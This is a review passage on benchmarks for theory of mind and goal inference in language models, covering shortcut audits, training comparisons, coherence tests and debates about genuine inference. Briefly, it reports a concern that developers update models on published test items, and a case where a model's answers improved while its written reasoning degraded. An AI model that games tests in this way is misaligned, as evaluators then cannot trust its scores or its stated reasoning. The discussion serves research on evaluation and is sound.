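In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues automated the search for simple rules. They gave a language model a small sample of questions and answers from a dataset and asked it to propose shortcuts. They then wrote each proposal as a fixed program and ran it on other questions.

A dataset was flagged if any rule beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The baseline was random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scored higher. A separate check measured how well features such as an option's length, or the words it shares with the story, predict whether the option is right. It flagged datasets that scored at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

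Four of the eight theory-of-mind datasets failed:

| Dataset | Examples of rules that worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost person in the chain of beliefs left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only room mentioned, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" the information; answer yes if the person's name appears in the text | 86% of the questions covered |
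| ToMi | Name the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% |

The rules did better than GPT-4o on these datasets. The audit did not flag OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions that only require tracking events are especially prone to shortcuts, and that questions about intentions are more robust.

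This is encouraging for the household tests, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that they contain no shortcut rules. The audit can find only rules that the language model proposes, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain. A rule can also work very well on one kind of question without reaching the threshold for the whole dataset.

MMToM-QA shows how this could happen. The simple rule that people don't want what they have seen and left behind is enough to answer the examples given earlier for three of the four kinds of goal question. If a model using this rule answered all 225 questions of those kinds correctly and guessed on the other 375, it would score about 69% overall, 19 points above chance and just under the threshold. The rule wouldn't help an observer in the maze, though it is arguably a sensible principle and not a shortcut.

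### What training on the answers shows

Zhong and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80% of MMToM-QA and tested it on the rest. Training it only on the correct answers, without explanations, raised its accuracy on the text-only version from 39.4% to 73.0%. They compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right.

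| Test | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, text only | 39.4% | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| MMToM-QA, video and text | 45.0% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| Same test in five new settings | 47.8% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| ToMATO, after training on OpenToM | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The model's score rose to 73.0% after training on fewer than 500 questions, so it probably learned something specific to this test. Before training, it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It may therefore have been following a misleading rule, as GPT-4 did, and could have gained a lot by reversing it. Zhong and colleagues also split the dataset into training and test sets at random. If they split it by question rather than by video, most of the 134 videos appear in both sets. The scores combine belief and goal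 questions, so it is unclear how much the model improved on goals.

The transfer tests favour training with reasoning, but some are stronger evidence than others. A rule about what people have seen and left behind would still work in the new MMToM-QA settings, which include outer space and a medieval castle, as long as the questions kept the same form. ExploreToM is one of the datasets the audit flagged, so the gain on it could come from shortcuts. ToMATO is the most convincing case because it was not flagged and consists of conversations. Training on OpenToM answers lowered the ToMATO score by 11 points, while training with reasoning raised it by three.

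In another check, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make small changes to stories to reverse the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the model trained on answers scored 83.1% on the originals and 66.0% on the altered versions. Its two error rates add up to 51%, so it got both versions right in at least 49% of the pairs. For the model trained with reasoning, the minimum was 70%. Zhong and colleagues did not run this check on MMToM-QA or MuMA-ToM, where it would have revealed more about goal inference.

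*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that training on answers often did as well as reinforcement learning, and suggested that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating mental states. Zhong and colleagues attribute these findings to the study's choice of datasets, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. In their own experiment, every training method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ExploreToM to between 94% and 96%, but lowered it on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%. On ExploreToM, the model's written reasoning got worse even as its answers improved. A language model judge gave the reasoning 4.5 out of 10 for logical consistency before reinforcement learning and 1.0 afterwards.

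### Do the answers fit together?

An observer could avoid every known shortcut and still interpret each situation in a different way. Muchovej and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit a single model of how costs, desires and beliefs lead to actions. They distinguish three properties:

- Coherence means that the observer combines costs, desires and beliefs systematically when it predicts an action.
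- Abstractness means that it does so in the same way in different situations.
- Consistency means that its inferences about mental states agree with its predictions of actions.

The coherence test used all 243 combinations of what a character believes, what the character likes and what two containers of fruit really hold. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model that used costs, desires and beliefs together. That model chooses the nearer container in 85% of cases, so GPT-4o could often agree with it just by predicting the nearer container. But GPT-4o agreed less with a rule that always chooses the nearer container, so it must have predicted some of the exceptions.

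GPT-4o mostly lacked the other two properties. As described earlier, its answers often changed when the researchers replaced the containers with film screenings, especially its inferences about what the character liked. To test consistency, the researchers used GPT-4o's predicted actions to calculate what it should infer about the character's mind, then compared this with what it did infer. They also tried a more lenient check that accepted any inference under which GPT-4o would have predicted the observed action. It fell well short of consistency on the first check and did not reach the near-perfect agreement they expected on the second.

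These tests are useful because an observer can't pass them just by matching an answer key. However, the researchers tested only one model, in November 2024, and deliberately avoided using people's answers as the standard, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Someone might reasonably walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but refuse to wait 90 minutes for a favourite kind of film. The characters also make no planning mistakes. A version for failed behaviour could compare predictions and inferences about the wasted key in a maze and about a cook who uses up an ingredient too early.

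### Are reasoning models more robust?

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. They wrote new stories based on small alterations that had made GPT-3 fail. Claude was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off. Across the 14 questions, it averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without. They argue that reasoning makes models better at reliably finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

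Two of the seven alterations were too hard for almost every model. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes out, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest and called the story a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. It seems at least as likely that Claude matched the story to a familiar one and gave the usual answer. A designer could test this by adding that Adu can see the suitcase from the door. If Claude still chose the chest, a failure to picture the scene would be a poor explanation.

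The study has several limits. Claude without reasoning is not the model its developers started from when they trained the reasoning version. The researchers gave partial credit when a model corrected itself after being asked why, and they report no human scores for the altered stories. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out shortcuts in all their tests.

Most of these stories are about beliefs and feelings, so they barely test goal inference. The researchers also discuss published scores on a text-only version of MMToM-QA with letters replacing the names of objects and places. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got about 95% of the belief questions right but only 57% to 60% of the goal questions, depending on how much reasoning it did. GPT-4o got 40% of the goal questions right. The percentages suggest the sample had only 98 goal questions, so even 60% is barely distinguishable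 from guessing. The more recent GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on goal questions with the real names, so the letters are probably not the main problem.

### What counts as genuine inference

De Haan and colleagues make no distinction between having a skill and acting as if one had it. In their view, earlier failures on altered stories show that models had the ability but could not use it reliably. Hu and colleagues think evaluations should instead test whether a model uses the same kind of computation as people. They imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child has to notice a mark on its own head, without recognising itself.

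A program that only looks up answers to multiplication problems could add the correct answer to its table each time it gets one wrong. Its score would rise without it learning to multiply. Hu and colleagues worry that companies do something similar when they update their models on published test items, so they recommend testing openly available models whose weights stay fixed.

Muchovej and colleagues take a position between the two. They require an observer to have one coherent model of how minds cause behaviour, but that model need not resemble the human one.

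Requiring an AI system to infer goals by the same mechanism as people is difficult in practice, because psychologists don't agree on what that mechanism is. People may infer goals by inverse planning, by imagining what they would do themselves, or by recognising features of a movement directly. Researchers also have to infer the mechanism largely from behaviour, so they need robustness tests anyway.

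Defining the ability as robust behaviour has a different weakness, because testers can only include the alterations they think of. Harder alterations may also test something other than the intended ability. Hu and colleagues discuss a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Some models still predicted that a character would believe the label when the story was changed to make the bag transparent. People also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A mistake could mean that the observer can't reason about beliefs or that it overlooked the word "transparent".

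The dispute matters most for goal inference when an assistant meets a kind of mistake that no test has covered. An observer that has memorised typical failures will not be able to infer the goal, but one that can work out how a person with limited foresight would act may still do so. Designers can test this without settling what "genuine" means. Hu and colleagues praise the AGENT benchmark because a model can learn from agents that cross a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then be tested on agents that go through a hole in a barrier. A test of failed behaviour could similarly give the observer examples of slips and detours, then ask about wasted keys, and success would be good evidence of goal inference on either view.

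### Which tests have passed which controls

No test of goal inference appears to have passed all six controls. Doors, Keys and Gems has the clearest irreversible failures but has passed only one control. Where a control depends on the observer, the table lists which observers passed or failed. A dash means there appears to be no published result.

| Test | Failed behaviour | Actions hidden | Options shuffled | Objects renamed | Evidence added gradually | Matched pairs | Simple rules |
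|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys and Gems | Yes | – | – | – | People passed | – | – |
| Mazes with changed key rules | No | – | – | – | – | People passed; language models failed with reusable keys | – |
| Block Words without a list | No | – | – | – | People partly passed | – | Completing words did almost as well as inverse planning |
| Planning problems given to language models | No | – | – | – | GPT-OSS passed; GPT-4o mostly failed | – | Landmark counting did as well as the best model on complete records |
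| Restaurant task | Yes, but few cases | – | – | – | Inverse planning with GPT-4o passed | Inverse planning with GPT-4o passed | – |
| MMToM-QA | Unfinished searches | – | – | Done, but most models scored near or below chance on goals | – | – | Not flagged |
| MuMA-ToM | Some failed help | – | – | – | – | – | Not flagged |
| IntentQA | Unclear | Failed: 52% without the video, against 20% for guessing | – | – | – | – | – |
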